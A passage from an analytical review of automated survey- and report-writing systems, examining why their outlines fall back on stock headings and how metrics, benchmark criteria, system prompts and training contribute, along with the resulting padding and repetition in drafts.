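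A softer version of the measure has a worse problem. Lai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct Large Language Models to Generate Scientific Literature Survey Step by Step*, describe their entry in a 2024 competition for survey-writing systems. The competition used soft heading recall, which doesn't decide whether two headings match. It starts by estimating how many different topics a list of headings $T$ covers:

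$$\text{card}(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{|T|} \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{|T|} \text{Sim}(t_i, t_j)}$$

Here $\text{Sim}$ is the embedding similarity of two headings, and each heading has a similarity of 1 with itself. Two identical headings therefore count as one topic, and two headings with a similarity of zero count as two. With $R$ for the human headings and $G$ for the generated ones, the recall is

$$\text{soft recall} = \frac{\text{card}(R) + \text{card}(G) - \text{card}(R \cup G)}{\text{card}(R)}$$

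The scores in the competition ran from 84.59% to 97.01%. The organisers' baseline got 91.03%, and Lai and colleagues got 95.84%.

The example Lai and colleagues print scored 97.78%. The human survey is about making neural networks interpretable, and its headings include "Why Is Interpretability Difficult?" and "Interpretability in Medicine". The generated outline has 16 sections, although the prompt specified six to ten, and they call it "somewhat lengthy and too detailed". It starts with "Introduction", whose first subheading is "Background and Importance of Explainable ML/AI", and ends with "Ethical Considerations and Regulations" and "Future Directions and Open Challenges".

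A hypothetical example shows how an outline can score that high without matching much. Embeddings of short academic phrases tend to be fairly similar whatever their topic. Suppose any two different headings have a similarity of 0.6, whether or not they come from the same outline. A human outline of ten headings then has a card of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or 1.56. A generated outline of 20 headings has a card of 1.61, and all 30 headings together have a card of 1.63. Soft recall is therefore 99%, although no generated heading is any closer to one human heading than to another.

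With a similarity of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the score would still be 85%. Longer outlines also score higher. At 0.6, a generated outline of five headings would score 92%. Real similarities would vary from pair to pair, so the actual scores contain some information, but 97.78% is very weak evidence that a model has found the right structure.

Precision addresses the problem of length but not that of stock headings, as the two-heading outline shows. A simple fix would be to remove the stock headings from both outlines before scoring and report the result next to the usual figure. The substitution test is one way to decide which headings are stock.

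### The section that people leave out

Matching also treats a stock section that the human author chose not to write as just another unmatched heading. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems with human surveys on 20 computer-science topics. It reports that human authors organise their surveys around what they want to emphasise, and may leave out a chapter on the future. The systems kept to a standard template "with remarkable consistency" and almost always included that chapter.

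This is the most direct statement in these papers that models use a stock section more than people do. But Sun and colleagues give no count to support it, and some of the pattern may come from the instructions the systems were given. Their longer prompt for OpenAI's deep-research agent asks for a historical timeline, open challenges, applications and a structure that follows academic survey conventions. An agent that follows this prompt will produce much of the stock outline. The other three systems use their developers' built-in prompts. One of them, SurveyForge, draws on the outlines of existing surveys and would reproduce their conventions.

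Another result in the same paper is at least consistent with the claim. Sun and colleagues used each survey to answer general questions, such as how it defines the topic or classifies techniques, and had a model judge which answer was better. Questions about future research were the only kind on which all four systems won more than half of the comparisons, with win rates between 52.5% and 69.2%. The comparisons appear to be with the human surveys. If so, a human survey without a chapter on the future would often lose on these questions. But the answers come from the finished texts, so a system could also win because its chapter on the future was good.

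Sun and colleagues also had a model judge rate the outlines from 1 to 5. When they gave the judge the human survey, with its score fixed at 5, the four systems averaged between 3.57 and 4.37. When the judge rated each outline alone, they averaged between 4.85 and 5.00. The human outlines averaged 4.93, lower than three of the four systems. Scores can't separate specific outlines from stock ones when nearly every outline is within a fraction of a point of the maximum, whatever the criteria.

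When scored with the human survey as a reference, outlines from three of the four systems did better on the ten older topics than on the ten newer ones. The deep-research agent scored 3.77 on the older topics and 3.37 on the newer, and AutoSurvey scored 4.03 and 3.73. The fourth system, LLM×MapReduce-V2, did about equally well on both.

This pattern might arise because models fall back on a template when they know less about a subject. It could also have several other causes, such as models having fewer papers to draw on. The score doesn't measure how generic an outline is.

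### Beyond computer science

Most of this evidence comes from computer-science surveys, so a frame that looks universal could simply be the one used in that field. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) widened the comparison to ten disciplines, from physics to sociology. It collected 100 human-written surveys in each discipline and tested 11 systems on 100 topics. A language model scored the outlines against criteria written for each discipline.

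SurveyForge's outlines scored highest, at 4.48 out of 5, although it ran on a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gemini's deep-research agent scored 4.24 and Qwen's 2.78. When Guo and colleagues asked two much larger models for a survey directly, without a special system, the outlines scored lower, at 2.30 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.03 for Qwen3-Max.

Of the study's results, those last two scores best reflect an ordinary user's request. They show that system design affects an outline more than model size does. The low-scoring outlines weren't necessarily generic. Qwen3-Max wrote about a fifth as many words as the human authors and Gemini 3 Pro less than a tenth, which left little room for sections. The scoring criteria are also a problem, since a sample calculation for computer science gives 60% of the outline score to identifying open problems and future directions.

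The scores largely agreed with the judgements of people with doctoral-level expertise. Seven computer scientists and 22 experts from the other nine disciplines compared pairs of surveys. The ranking of systems by outline score correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.77 in computer science and 0.90 in the other disciplines. When the same kind of judge gave a single overall score without the detailed criteria, the correlation in computer science was −0.13. Experts therefore tend to prefer the outlines that score highly with the detailed criteria, even if part of the score comes from including a section on future work.

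Performance varied by discipline. AutoSurvey scored 3.64 in computer science but 2.99 in psychology, which Guo and colleagues attribute to a collection of papers taken mostly from arXiv and to rigid hierarchies that don't suit theoretical frameworks. This would fit the idea of a stock outline made for technologies, but the scores are poor evidence about outlines because they also cover text and references, and each discipline has its own criteria.

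Bao and colleagues report separate figures for outlines in a second discipline, medicine. They conclude that medical outlines are easier for models because many medical reviews follow the same sequence of introduction, methods, results and discussion. A model that reproduces those headings is following a genre convention, as readers of a medical review would want.

Their numbers are inconclusive, however. In the detailed analysis, their system's first-level score is higher for medicine than for computer science (45.38% against 38.43%). In the main results table, the medical score is 30.22%, which is lower than the computer science score. The order also reverses for the other two systems they tested in both fields.

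Guo and colleagues also compared the generated surveys with the human ones by similarity of meaning. One of their two measures, as they define it, compares each generated item with its closest human counterpart in the surveys on all topics. Stock content can therefore score highly, because a heading such as "Future directions" will have a close match whatever the survey is about.

The system with the highest average on this measure was SciSage. In a case study, Guo and colleagues describe SciSage's output as a "generic template" that leaves out the central contributions of the human survey on the same topic. (The published scores need some caution. With the similarity threshold of 0.95 that the paper reports, the formula can't give more than 0.05, but SciSage averaged 0.41.)

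### A measure across topics

Pooling the topics is the right way to measure how generic an outline is, but it is a mistake when judging whether an outline fits its subject.

A measure could work like this. Someone asks a model for outlines on a set of unrelated topics, using the same plain request each time, and replaces the name of the topic in every heading with a blank. "Challenges of desalination" and "Challenges of beekeeping" both become "Challenges of ___". For each heading in an outline, the next step is to find the share of topics in which that heading appears. The outline's score is the average of those shares:

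$$\text{recurrence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{topics whose outline has heading } i}{\text{all topics}}$$

The following values are invented to illustrate the calculation and assume ten topics. A heading found only in its own outline gets 0.1, because that is one outline out of ten.

| Outline A | Share of topics | Outline B | Share of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1.0 | Introduction | 1.0 |
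| Background | 0.9 | Why water crosses the membrane and salt does not | 0.1 |
| Applications | 0.8 | What sets the minimum energy per cubic metre | 0.1 |
| Challenges | 0.9 | How membranes foul | 0.1 |
| How membranes foul | 0.1 | How operators clean them | 0.1 |
| Where the brine goes | 0.1 | Where the brine goes | 0.1 |
| Future directions | 1.0 | What it costs | 0.5 |
| Conclusion | 1.0 | Conclusion | 0.9 |
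| **Average** | **0.73** | **Average** | **0.36** |

Outline A scores 0.73 even though it has two specific headings. Outline B keeps an introduction and a conclusion, as most readers would want, and scores 0.36. Even an outline with no shared headings would score 0.1, so any reported result has to include the number of topics.

A model's score, like any count of stock headings, needs to be compared with a human score on the same topics. The comparison also accounts for genre conventions without anyone having to list them, because a convention raises both scores.

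One weakness of the measure is that its result depends on how headings are matched. A model could call the same section "Challenges" for one topic, "Open problems" for another and "Limitations" for a third, and exact matching would treat these as three different headings. Matching by meaning would group them, but it needs a similarity threshold, and the soft-recall example shows that embedding similarities can be misleading. Comparing the questions that sections answer, as QUDsim does for finished texts, might work better, but it would rely on another model. The result also depends on the choice of topics, as it does in the substitution test.

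Nor does a low score make an outline good. "Automation by Humans" would score very well.

Much of the human data needed to compare model outlines with human ones already exists. Zhu and colleagues collected outlines in computer science, mathematics, physics and several other fields, and Guo and colleagues have released the outlines of their 1,000 surveys, with equal numbers from each discipline. The comparison still needs a matching set from current models, given only the bare request with no system around them. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues counted how often stock headings occur, and the main results that Guo and colleagues report don't include such a count either. Among these five papers, only the 2023 comparison measures stock vocabulary in both model and human outlines. Stock words made up 13.2% of heading words for gpt-3.5-turbo and 11.1% for human authors.

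## Where stock sections come from: instructions, scoring and training

Stock headings in an outline may come from a developer's prompt, a benchmark that gives points for them, or the model's training data. Counting the headings doesn't show which of these they came from. The source matters to anyone who wants to remove them, because a developer can quickly delete a line from a prompt, but users can't change what a model learned in training.

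### Sections that the prompt requires

SurveyG, a survey-writing system, gathers a lot of information about a field before it outlines anything. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Hierarchical Citation Graph for Automated Survey Generation*, describe how it retrieves about 1,500 candidate papers and links them by citation and by the similarity of their summaries. It then ranks the papers by

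$$\text{trend score} = \frac{\text{citations}}{1 + \text{years since publication}}$$

A paper with 900 citations after eight years scores 100, and one with 300 citations after a single year scores 150. The top-scoring papers form a "foundation" layer, which works best with eight to ten papers. The rest go into a "development" or a "frontier" layer, depending on whether they appeared before a cut-off year. The system groups related papers within each layer and follows citation links from each foundation paper to later work. A model then summarises every group and citation path.

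These summaries contain much of what a specific outline needs, such as which papers belong together and which ideas grew out of which. But the outline prompt also requires a fixed order, from foundations through core and advanced work to applications and the future. The outline must include an introduction, a section on foundational concepts, dedicated sections for applications and for "Future Trends/Challenges", and a conclusion.

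SurveyG's surveys have 8 to 12 main sections. If each required topic gets one section, the prompt fixes five of them, roughly half, before the system retrieves any papers. The others can still be specific, because the prompt tells the model to group work by families of methods and tie each subsection to evidence from the graph. A second agent then scores the outline and suggests improvements, but "without altering the overall structure", so it can't remove the required sections.

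The prompt for drafting subsections similarly requires each one to have at least 400 words and end on remaining challenges or future directions. The paper's sample subsection, on systems that look up documents before they answer, ends with computing demands, the difficulty of coordinating modules, and a prediction that future research will work on efficiency. An average survey has about 64,000 tokens (word pieces) and a subsection about 800, so each survey has about 80 such endings.

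The evidence for instructions as a cause is therefore strong for SurveyG. The prompt requires these sections, so their presence doesn't show whether the model would add them by default. Nguyen and colleagues removed the citation paths, the grouping and the second agent one at a time, and each change lowered the structure score from 88.5 to about 85 out of 100. They didn't test the system without the instruction to include these sections, which would only mean deleting a few lines from the prompt and running the system again on the same graph.

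The frame may also limit how much the graph can improve the outline. Experts preferred SurveyG's full surveys to SurveyForge's 64% of the time, but its outlines only 55% of the time. One possible reason is that both systems start from a conventional frame, since SurveyForge uses human outlines as its guide. Another is that outlines are harder to tell apart than full surveys.

A citation graph doesn't have to lead to a frame like this. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightRAG*, build one too, but they take the headings from it. Their system reads the passages in which researchers describe earlier work, usually in a "Related Work" section, and extracts the phrases they use to classify it. The support for a phrase $c$ as a label for paper $p$, written $w(c,p)$, is the number of citing papers that describe $p$ that way. The system then looks for the set of headings $C$ that maximises

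$$\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{p} w(c,p) + \sum_{p} w(A(p),p) - \lambda|C|$$

where $A(p)$ is the section to which the system assigns paper $p$, and $\lambda$ is a fixed cost for each heading. Suppose the cost is 5. If citing papers use the phrase "query planning" 12 times, it adds at least 12 to the total as a heading and costs 5. "Future directions" doesn't describe any existing paper, so it adds nothing and still costs 5.

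Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the system builds an approximate one from the top down. A model then revises it, partly to remove vague or redundant headings, and each remaining heading becomes a section of the survey. The revision is needed because the formula gives common phrases high scores. For example, "deep learning methods" would score very well even though it fits hundreds of topics. Lin and colleagues showed that a system can plan a whole survey from its sources, but they changed much more than the frame, so we can't tell from their results how a frame affects quality.

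### Why developers supply a template

Developers have a practical reason to write some headings themselves. In a survey-writing system, the next program has to find the sections and their levels in the outline. If the model returns a paragraph of prose, or four heading levels where the program expects three, later steps may fail.

*InteractiveSurvey* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the model an outline template with some titles already in place and has it fill in the blanks. The paper reports that the model kept to the format "significantly better" this way than when it wrote the whole outline itself, and recommends the method for less powerful models. It gives no figure for the improvement, which concerns only the format. A template that fixed the number of levels but left every title blank might make the format just as predictable without committing the survey to a section on future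 directions.

In the finished outline, the headings "Abstract", "Introduction", "Future Directions" and "Conclusion" come from the developers. The other headings are names for groups of papers. The user chooses how to sort the papers, such as by research method. The system then retrieves the relevant passages, writes a description of each paper and groups papers with similar descriptions. A model names all the groups at once so that the names fit together.

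Anyone applying the substitution test to such an outline should leave out the titles the developers supplied. Otherwise the result partly measures the template, and a better model wouldn't change that part.

The system also looks up passages for each subheading in the sections named after groups of papers, but it writes the fixed sections last, using only the sections it has already written. This is sensible for an abstract or a conclusion, but it means the system writes "Future Directions" without searching for what researchers in the field plan to do next.

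Users can at least change the outline before drafting starts. In a trial with 34 researchers, the system scored 84.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which had no questions about whether the headings suited the subject.

### What benchmarks give points for

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, to compare systems and decide what to improve. If a benchmark awards points for stock sections, developers have a reason to keep them.

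*DR. BENCH* (2025) tests research-report agents on 214 tasks, from the history of climate negotiations to adopting a stray cat. Half of a report's quality score comes from task-specific criteria written by experts, worth up to 30 points. The other half comes from 48 general criteria applied to every report, worth up to 73 points. Six of the general criteria, together worth 10 points, are a "clear three-part structure (introduction, body, conclusion)", background in the introduction, a summary of findings in the conclusion, a closing insight or call to action, "actionable recommendations or future directions", and "innovative ideas or future research directions".

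Because each half counts equally, those 10 general points are worth about as much as 4 task-specific ones. In the stray-cat task, a report that had the full frame but omitted secured windows, scratching posts, nail care and a quiet place for the litter box could still score slightly higher on quality than a report that covered all four but had none of the frame.

The final score is quality multiplied by one factor for staying on topic and another for citing trustworthy sources. If the top-ranked system, Qwen's deep-research agent, lost all 10 points, its final score would fall by about 3.7, based on its average values. That is more than the 3.3-point gap between first and fifth place.

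Those figures are an upper limit on what stock headings are worth, because a report without them could still earn most of the points by giving the background in an opening paragraph and making recommendations wherever they are relevant. *DR. BENCH* also gives points for avoiding "vague or repetitive statements" and for not simply repeating existing conclusions. Still, the judge is a language model that checks each criterion separately, so the easiest way to make sure it finds future directions is to add a section with that name.

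*DR. BENCH* scores finished reports, while *SurveyEval* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores outlines directly, with up to 10 points for each of three criteria. The structure criterion rewards "field-appropriate schemas", such as a chronological order or a classification by method. The content value criterion covers research gaps, conceptual frameworks, trends, limitations and future directions. The descriptiveness criterion rewards precise titles that avoid "vague or overly broad phrasing". A section titled "Future directions" could therefore gain points for content value and lose some for descriptiveness.

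The systems differed least on descriptiveness, the criterion that would penalise vague headings, and most on content value, the criterion that names limitations and future directions. Across seven systems writing on computer science, average scores ranged from 7.00 to 8.97 for descriptiveness, 5.30 to 8.30 for structure and 1.70 to 7.28 for content value. The ranges follow the same order in the other six disciplines. An outline can also score well on content value by including conceptual frameworks, so the averages don't show how much of the difference comes from stock sections.

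Zhao and colleagues justify rewarding familiar structures by saying that they help readers find information quickly. This is the best argument for templates from the reader's side, though *SurveyEval* doesn't test it on readers. Whether familiar headings help probably depends on what the reader is looking for. Someone who wants to know the drawbacks of desalination but has never heard of brine will go straight to "Challenges", while someone who lives near a plant and worries about the brine will find it faster under "Where the brine goes". A researcher could test this by timing how long people take to find particular answers in the same text under each set of headings.

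They also see the drawbacks of templates. They describe the texts produced by systems that write whole papers as "often rigid and template-driven", with less depth of analysis and fewer perspectives as a result.

In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an outline gets only 3 out of 5 for hierarchical clarity if it "lacks diversity in organization style" and its subtopics tend to follow a repetitive format. An outline that divides every section into overview, methods and challenges would lose points. To get 5, an outline should adapt its style to the content.

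This criterion concerns variety within one outline. A judge that reads one outline at a time can't detect whether a system produces the same varied outline for every topic. The systems' scores on this criterion also differed little. Three survey-writing systems, each run with three different models, averaged between 3.97 and 4.16, while human surveys averaged 4.78.

Other criteria in the same benchmark favour stock sections. Zhang and colleagues score the finished survey from 1 to 5 on seven measures of academic value, two of which are research gaps and future work. For research gaps, the prompt directs the judge to the "Gap/Future Work" section.

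Annotators used the same seven measures to choose the benchmark's human reference surveys, keeping only those that averaged at least 4. A survey with the lowest mark for both research gaps and future work would be discarded even with perfect marks on the other five measures, because it would average 27/7, or 3.86. Nearly all the human surveys in the benchmark therefore discuss gaps or future work, and using them to estimate how often people write such a section would give too high a figure.

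The table applies these criteria to the two desalination outlines from the beginning, one with headings such as "Applications" and "Challenges" and the other with headings such as "How membranes foul". The last column is an estimate based on the wording of each criterion, not a test result.

| Benchmark | Criterion | What the judge reads | Outline it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DR. BENCH* | Introduction, body and conclusion | Finished report | Stock |
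| *DR. BENCH* | Recommendations or future directions | Finished report | Stock |
| Zhao and colleagues | Structure suited to the field | Outline | Could be either |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gaps, limitations, future directions | Outline | Stock |
| Zhao and colleagues | Precise titles | Outline | Specific |
| Zhang and colleagues | Variety of organisation | Outline | Specific, if the stock sections all have the same subheadings |
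| Zhang and colleagues | Research gaps and future work | Finished survey | Stock |

The outline judge for WebWeaver, a research-report agent, scores outlines partly on whether they go beyond standard templates. This criterion more clearly favours specific headings.

Incentives like these make scoring a plausible cause of stock sections, but the three benchmark papers don't show that it causes them. To show that, someone would have to develop the same system twice, once with these points and once without, and compare the outlines.

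The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave systems the judges' comments on 40 low-scoring surveys the systems had written, and had them revise each survey once. All seven scores rose, including those for research gaps and future work, although the systems couldn't add any references. So systems change their text to suit a scoring scheme when they receive feedback from it. But the experiment kept the outlines fixed, so it can't show that they change headings in the same way.

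It isn't clear that the outline scores measure much that matters in the finished survey. Across 40 generated surveys, the correlation between outline quality and overall academic value was only 0.24, which could easily arise by chance in a sample that small. The outline scores also varied so little that even a real relationship would be hard to detect.

### What a model learns from human surveys

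Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in documents that people wrote. Many survey papers have an introduction, a section on future work and a conclusion. Given only a survey's title, a model is more likely to be right if it predicts one of these sections than if it predicts a heading about a particular mechanism.

Always picking the most likely continuation could make a model's outlines more generic than the human outlines it learned from. Suppose that after "Introduction", 20% of human surveys continue with "Background", and the other 80% continue with one of 40 specific headings, each in 2% of surveys. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives "Background" a probability of 20%, making it the most likely heading. If the system always picks the most likely heading, it will write "Background" every time. If it picks at random according to the probabilities,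 it will write "Background" one time in five, as people do.

Zhu and colleagues' models used more template words than the human outlines they were trained on. One reason may be that the models always chose the most likely heading, but they may also have had too little information about their subjects.

If stock sections are the ones a model can write with the least knowledge, generated surveys should also come closest to human surveys in those sections. This holds in *DeepSurvey-Bench*, which compared the two on seven measures. For all nine combinations of system and model, the gap was smallest on future work, at 0.48 to 0.86 points. It was 0.88 to 1.20 points on a closely related measure, how well a survey identifies what is missing from existing research. This difference would be expected if the systems' proposals for future work were fairly generic, but the scores come from finished texts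 written with models from 2024, and the systems' prompts may have had their own requirements for future work.

After prediction training, developers usually tune a model on human feedback, which makes it more likely to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested whether this tuning also makes writing more uniform. One group of people wrote argumentative essays without help, one had suggestions from GPT-3, which had only been through prediction training, and one had suggestions from InstructGPT, which had been tuned on human feedback.

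Essays by different people were more alike in the InstructGPT group than in the other two. The effect came mainly from the text that InstructGPT contributed, while the parts that people wrote themselves stayed as varied. GPT-3 caused no significant loss of diversity, which is evidence that the sameness came from the tuned model and not from model suggestions in general. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) suggests that this happens because the people who rate answers tend to prefer text that feels familiar.

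Both models are now several generations old, and the participants were writing essays with a model's suggestions, not asking it for outlines. The 2026 studies of stories and opinion essays cover recent models and found a good deal of sameness, but they compared those models with human writers, so they can't separate the effect of feedback tuning from that of the original training. A suitable test for outlines would have a current open model outline the same set of unrelated topics before and after tuning. The untuned version can't reliably follow a request, so it would need the opening of a document to continue, such as a title followed by the word "Contents". The tuned version should get the same opening, since different prompts could otherwise explain different headings.

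## How a stock heading becomes padding in the draft

Suppose a system plans a 10,000-word report as eight sections of 1,250 words each. If six of the headings are stock ones, such as "Background" and "Challenges" in the desalination example, the system has committed 7,500 words to them before reading any sources. Those sections could still turn out well, depending on what the system finds to put under each heading during drafting and what it does when it finds too little.

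*AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompts for its survey-writing system, so we can follow a heading from the outline to the draft.

### The heading as search query

AutoSurvey retrieves 1,200 papers on a topic from a database of 530,000. Their abstracts don't fit into one prompt, so the system splits them at random into batches, has a model outline the survey from each batch, and merges the results into one outline. In the experiments, this outline was set to eight sections. Every section and subsection gets a title and a one-sentence description, and the outline does not change after that.

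The system uses each subsection's description twice. It first fetches the 60 papers whose abstracts are closest in meaning to the description, then pastes the description into the writing prompt as the details of what to write. If the description is vague, the system therefore tends to fetch general papers and then prompts the model to write in general terms.

The paper's sample survey, on recognising emotions with language models, has an introduction of this kind. It spends a sentence each on what emotion recognition could do for healthcare, education and entertainment. Most of those sentences would fit a survey of eye tracking with few changes. Judging by their titles, at least six of the introduction's eleven references are surveys or overviews, including one on "Recent Trends, Applications, Challenges, and Beyond". Introductions normally cite overviews, so this is only a hint that vague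 queries retrieve them, but a model working from overviews has few specific details to use.

The model also has to reach a minimum length, which the writing prompt states twice without giving an upper limit. If the minimum is 800 words and the 60 papers contain only 300 words' worth of material on the heading, the model can repeat itself, generalise or add things from memory, but it can't stop at 300 words and still follow the prompt.

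Wang, Guo and colleagues examined 100 claims that the cited papers didn't support. In 51% of them, the model had applied a finding more broadly than the source did. They take this as a sign that the model still relies heavily on what it learned in training. Pressure to fill space could produce the same error. They tested surveys of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens but didn't break these 100 claims down by length, so we can't tell how often that pressure was the cause.

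A word count doesn't always lead to padding. In Song's comparison of seven systems, SuperWriter, which sets a word count for every paragraph, averaged about 6,600 characters when working on single chapters, against 2,400 for a single call to the model. Its texts also scored highest for specificity, at 8.0 out of 10, though the model that wrote them also scored them. SuperWriter had plenty of material because it was working from existing texts. A length target is a problem when it exceeds what the sources can fill, and a planner that sets the target before reading the sources can't check for this.

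### Sections drafted apart

AutoSurvey drafts its subsections in parallel, which is much faster than writing them in order. Each call to the model includes the whole outline but no text from the other subsections, because none exists yet.

The outline of the emotion survey lists nearly the same topic twice, as subsection 1.4, "Multimodal Emotion Recognition using LLMs", and subsection 2.3, "Integrating LLMs with Other Modalities for Multimodal Emotion Recognition". Searches for the two would return many of the same papers, and two model calls would summarise them, each without the other's text in its prompt. The introduction also covers mental health, which is the topic of subsection 5.2.

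After drafting, the system sends each subsection back to the model for polishing, together with the subsections before and after it. The paper says this step eliminates redundancy, but the model is prompted only to improve coherence and smooth connections while keeping "all the essence and core information" intact. A model that follows this prompt can tidy up a repeated point but can't delete it. No polishing call includes both 1.4 and 2.3, because two other subsections lie between them. The sample survey's 18 subsections form 153 possible pairs, of which only 17 are neighbours.

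When Wang, Guo and colleagues left out what they call the reflection phase, the average quality score went from 4.57 to 4.56 out of 5. That phase may include only the citation check, so this isn't a clean test of the polishing. The score is also not very sensitive, since removing paper retrieval altogether lowered it only to 4.44.

Developers still use parallel drafting in 2026, but their safeguards differ. *Wyvern* (2026) writes all sections at once and gives each one the summaries of all the sources, so nothing stops five sections from using the same finding. *SearchArt* (2026) also drafts chapters in isolation, but gives each chapter only the evidence that the outline has tagged for it, so two chapters can share a source only if the planner assigned it to both. *CogGen* (2026) drafts in parallel and has a reviewer read the whole draft and suggest changes to the outline.

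*TVIR* (2026) writes one section at a time, which is slower, but includes the titles, summaries and subsection structures of the earlier sections in the prompt. That should be enough to catch a second section on multimodal emotion recognition. It might not catch a statistic repeated in three places, because a summary can easily leave it out.

### Counting repeated claims

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM×MapReduce-V2*, measured this kind of repetition. They had a model list the factual claims in each section of a survey, then remove every claim that repeated another anywhere in the text. They tested four methods of generating surveys on the same 20 topics, all with the same Gemini model. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

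| Method | Unique claims per survey | Share of claims that were unique | Claims before removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing, no outline | 79 | 74.6% | about 106 |
| Direct writing from an outline | 135 | 73.0% | about 185 |
| AutoSurvey | 423 | 32.0% | about 1,324 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 475 | 52.2% | about 909 |

About two-thirds of AutoSurvey's claims were repeats. The first two rows come closest to testing outlining by itself. With an outline, the model made 72% more distinct claims and hardly repeated itself more, so planning before writing doesn't seem to cause the repetition.

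Drafting sections separately is a more likely cause of the repetition, though its effect is hard to separate from that of length, because a text with 1,300 claims has more chances to repeat itself than one with 100. Length can't be the whole explanation, since LLM×MapReduce-V2 produced more distinct claims than AutoSurvey with far fewer repeats. For each section, its plan specifies what to extract from the papers and how to analyse them. It also writes a parent section after its subsections and includes their text in the prompt. Even so, nearly half of its claims were repeats.

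The test also put AutoSurvey at a disadvantage by replacing its usual database with only the papers cited by a human survey on the topic, about 179 on average. At 60 papers per subsection, an outline with 18 subsections would use each paper an average of about six times. A larger pool of papers would probably reduce that repetition.

The ordinary quality scores in the same study did not reflect this problem. AutoSurvey scored 92.9 out of 100 for language, and a third of that score is for avoiding redundancy. But the judge read one section at a time, so it could not detect when a section repeated an earlier one.

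Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, avoided this by comparing paragraphs in pairs. GPT-4o scored up to 30 pairs from each report, where 4 means no overlap. They left out the first and last paragraphs, in which some repetition is normal. On 100 requests, the four commercial agents scored as follows:

| Agent | Average length in tokens | Score for lack of repetition |
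|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 |

The shortest reports had the least repetition and the longest had the most. Fan and colleagues say that agents writing such reports often rely too much on a few sources and reuse them across sections with slightly different wording. That fits the mechanism described here, but they didn't examine the agents' outlines, and the reports date from August and September 2025.

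Another way to detect padding is to test how much a reader can learn from the text. Wang, Guo and colleagues had a Claude model answer 50 multiple-choice questions about the research literature. It got 58.4% right unaided, 67.6% with a 32,000-token AutoSurvey survey to consult, and 65.2% with a survey of the same length produced by a simpler method that had no outline. The difference between the two surveys is about one question. With 20 of the papers instead, roughly 30,000 tokens, the model got 73.6%, but the researchers had used the answer options to pick those papers, so the papers were bound to help.

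### Whether a better outline gives a better text

None of these measurements distinguishes stock headings from specific ones. Two experiments come closer by changing how a system plans and then scoring the finished text.

*ScaffoldAgent* (2026) uses a tree of headings as its outline, which the system can expand, prune or revise as it researches. With all three actions, its reports scored 48.27 for quality. Without pruning they scored 44.72, and without revision 43.09. With neither, they scored 41.73, and in some runs the outline kept growing until the budget ran out. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) compared two ways of outlining on five topics. One merges outlines from separate groups of papers in a single step, much as AutoSurvey does, and the other builds the outline gradually as the system reads. The gradual method raised the finished surveys' coverage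 score by 0.46 and their structure score by 0.33.

So the planning method does affect the text. But in both experiments, changing the planning method also changed the evidence, and the improvement may have come from the evidence. A writer with better sources might have done as well under the old headings.

Song's comparison seems to address the question directly, because it scores outlines and texts separately. Correlations between outline and text on particular qualities, such as relevance, are moderate, at about 0.45 to 0.58. The correlation between overall outline quality and overall text quality is 0.43. With only seven systems to rank, a correlation would need to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

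The figure also depends on which outline scores are used, because the paper contains two conflicting sets. In one, the single call to the model comes last and a system called CogWriter comes second. In the other, the single call comes fourth and CogWriter last. Ranking the systems by their average scores and comparing them with the same overall text scores gives a correlation of −0.29 for the first set and 0.57 for the second, so the result is too unstable to support much.

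There are reasons for caution besides the shared writer and judge and the use of existing texts. The larger set of outline scores covers about 89 cases, and people checked only four of them. Three of the seven systems don't normally make an outline, so it is unclear what their outline scores mean. Song also points out that the step from outline to text was uncontrolled, so a system could lose the benefit of a good plan by following it badly.

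What remains is a modest conclusion, that a better outline need not give a better text. The choice of writer can matter more. Xi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *OmniThink*, measured knowledge density, which is the number of distinct facts in an article divided by its length. They tested a method that writes from retrieved pages without an outline, and a version of it that outlines first:

| Writing model | Density without outline | Density with outline |
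|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.11 | 19.70 |
| Qwen-Plus | 10.32 | 11.31 |
| o1-preview | 10.49 | 10.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.32 | 10.44 |

Adding an outline lowered the density for two models, raised it for one and barely changed it for the fourth. The choice of model made a much larger difference. GPT-4o scored at least 19 with all five methods in the study, while no other model scored above 12 with any of them. Article length could account for some of that gap, since a short article has less room for repetition.

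A dense article isn't necessarily a good one, and GPT-4o could be wordy too. Using STORM, another outline-based method, it wrote an article on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and repeated several times that DeepMind had developed the program. Xi and colleagues also draft sections in parallel, but they then give the model the whole article and ask it to remove redundant information. Unlike AutoSurvey's polishing step, this lets the model compare sections that are far apart and cut one of them.

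The writing stage can also improve a plan by leaving out part of it. In the system that Jia and colleagues built, the writing instructions for each section consist of its title, its description and a note on how it advances the report's main argument and connects with neighbouring sections. The outline for a report on World Health Organization documents included a chart, but the writing stage did not produce it because the research hadn't turned up enough figures to plot. Missing figures are easy to notice, whereas a model asked for a section on challenges can nearly always write something. To leave out such a section, a system would need a rule for what counts as too little material.

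## Asking for a specific outline: prompts, examples and training on human outlines

The easiest way to keep a stock section such as "Challenges" out of a report is to tell the model not to plan one. A user can also ask for headings that are questions or claims instead of labels, or require a sentence under each heading on what the section will establish. These rules are sensible, but none of the research below compares outlines written with and without them.

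### Rules that a stock heading can satisfy

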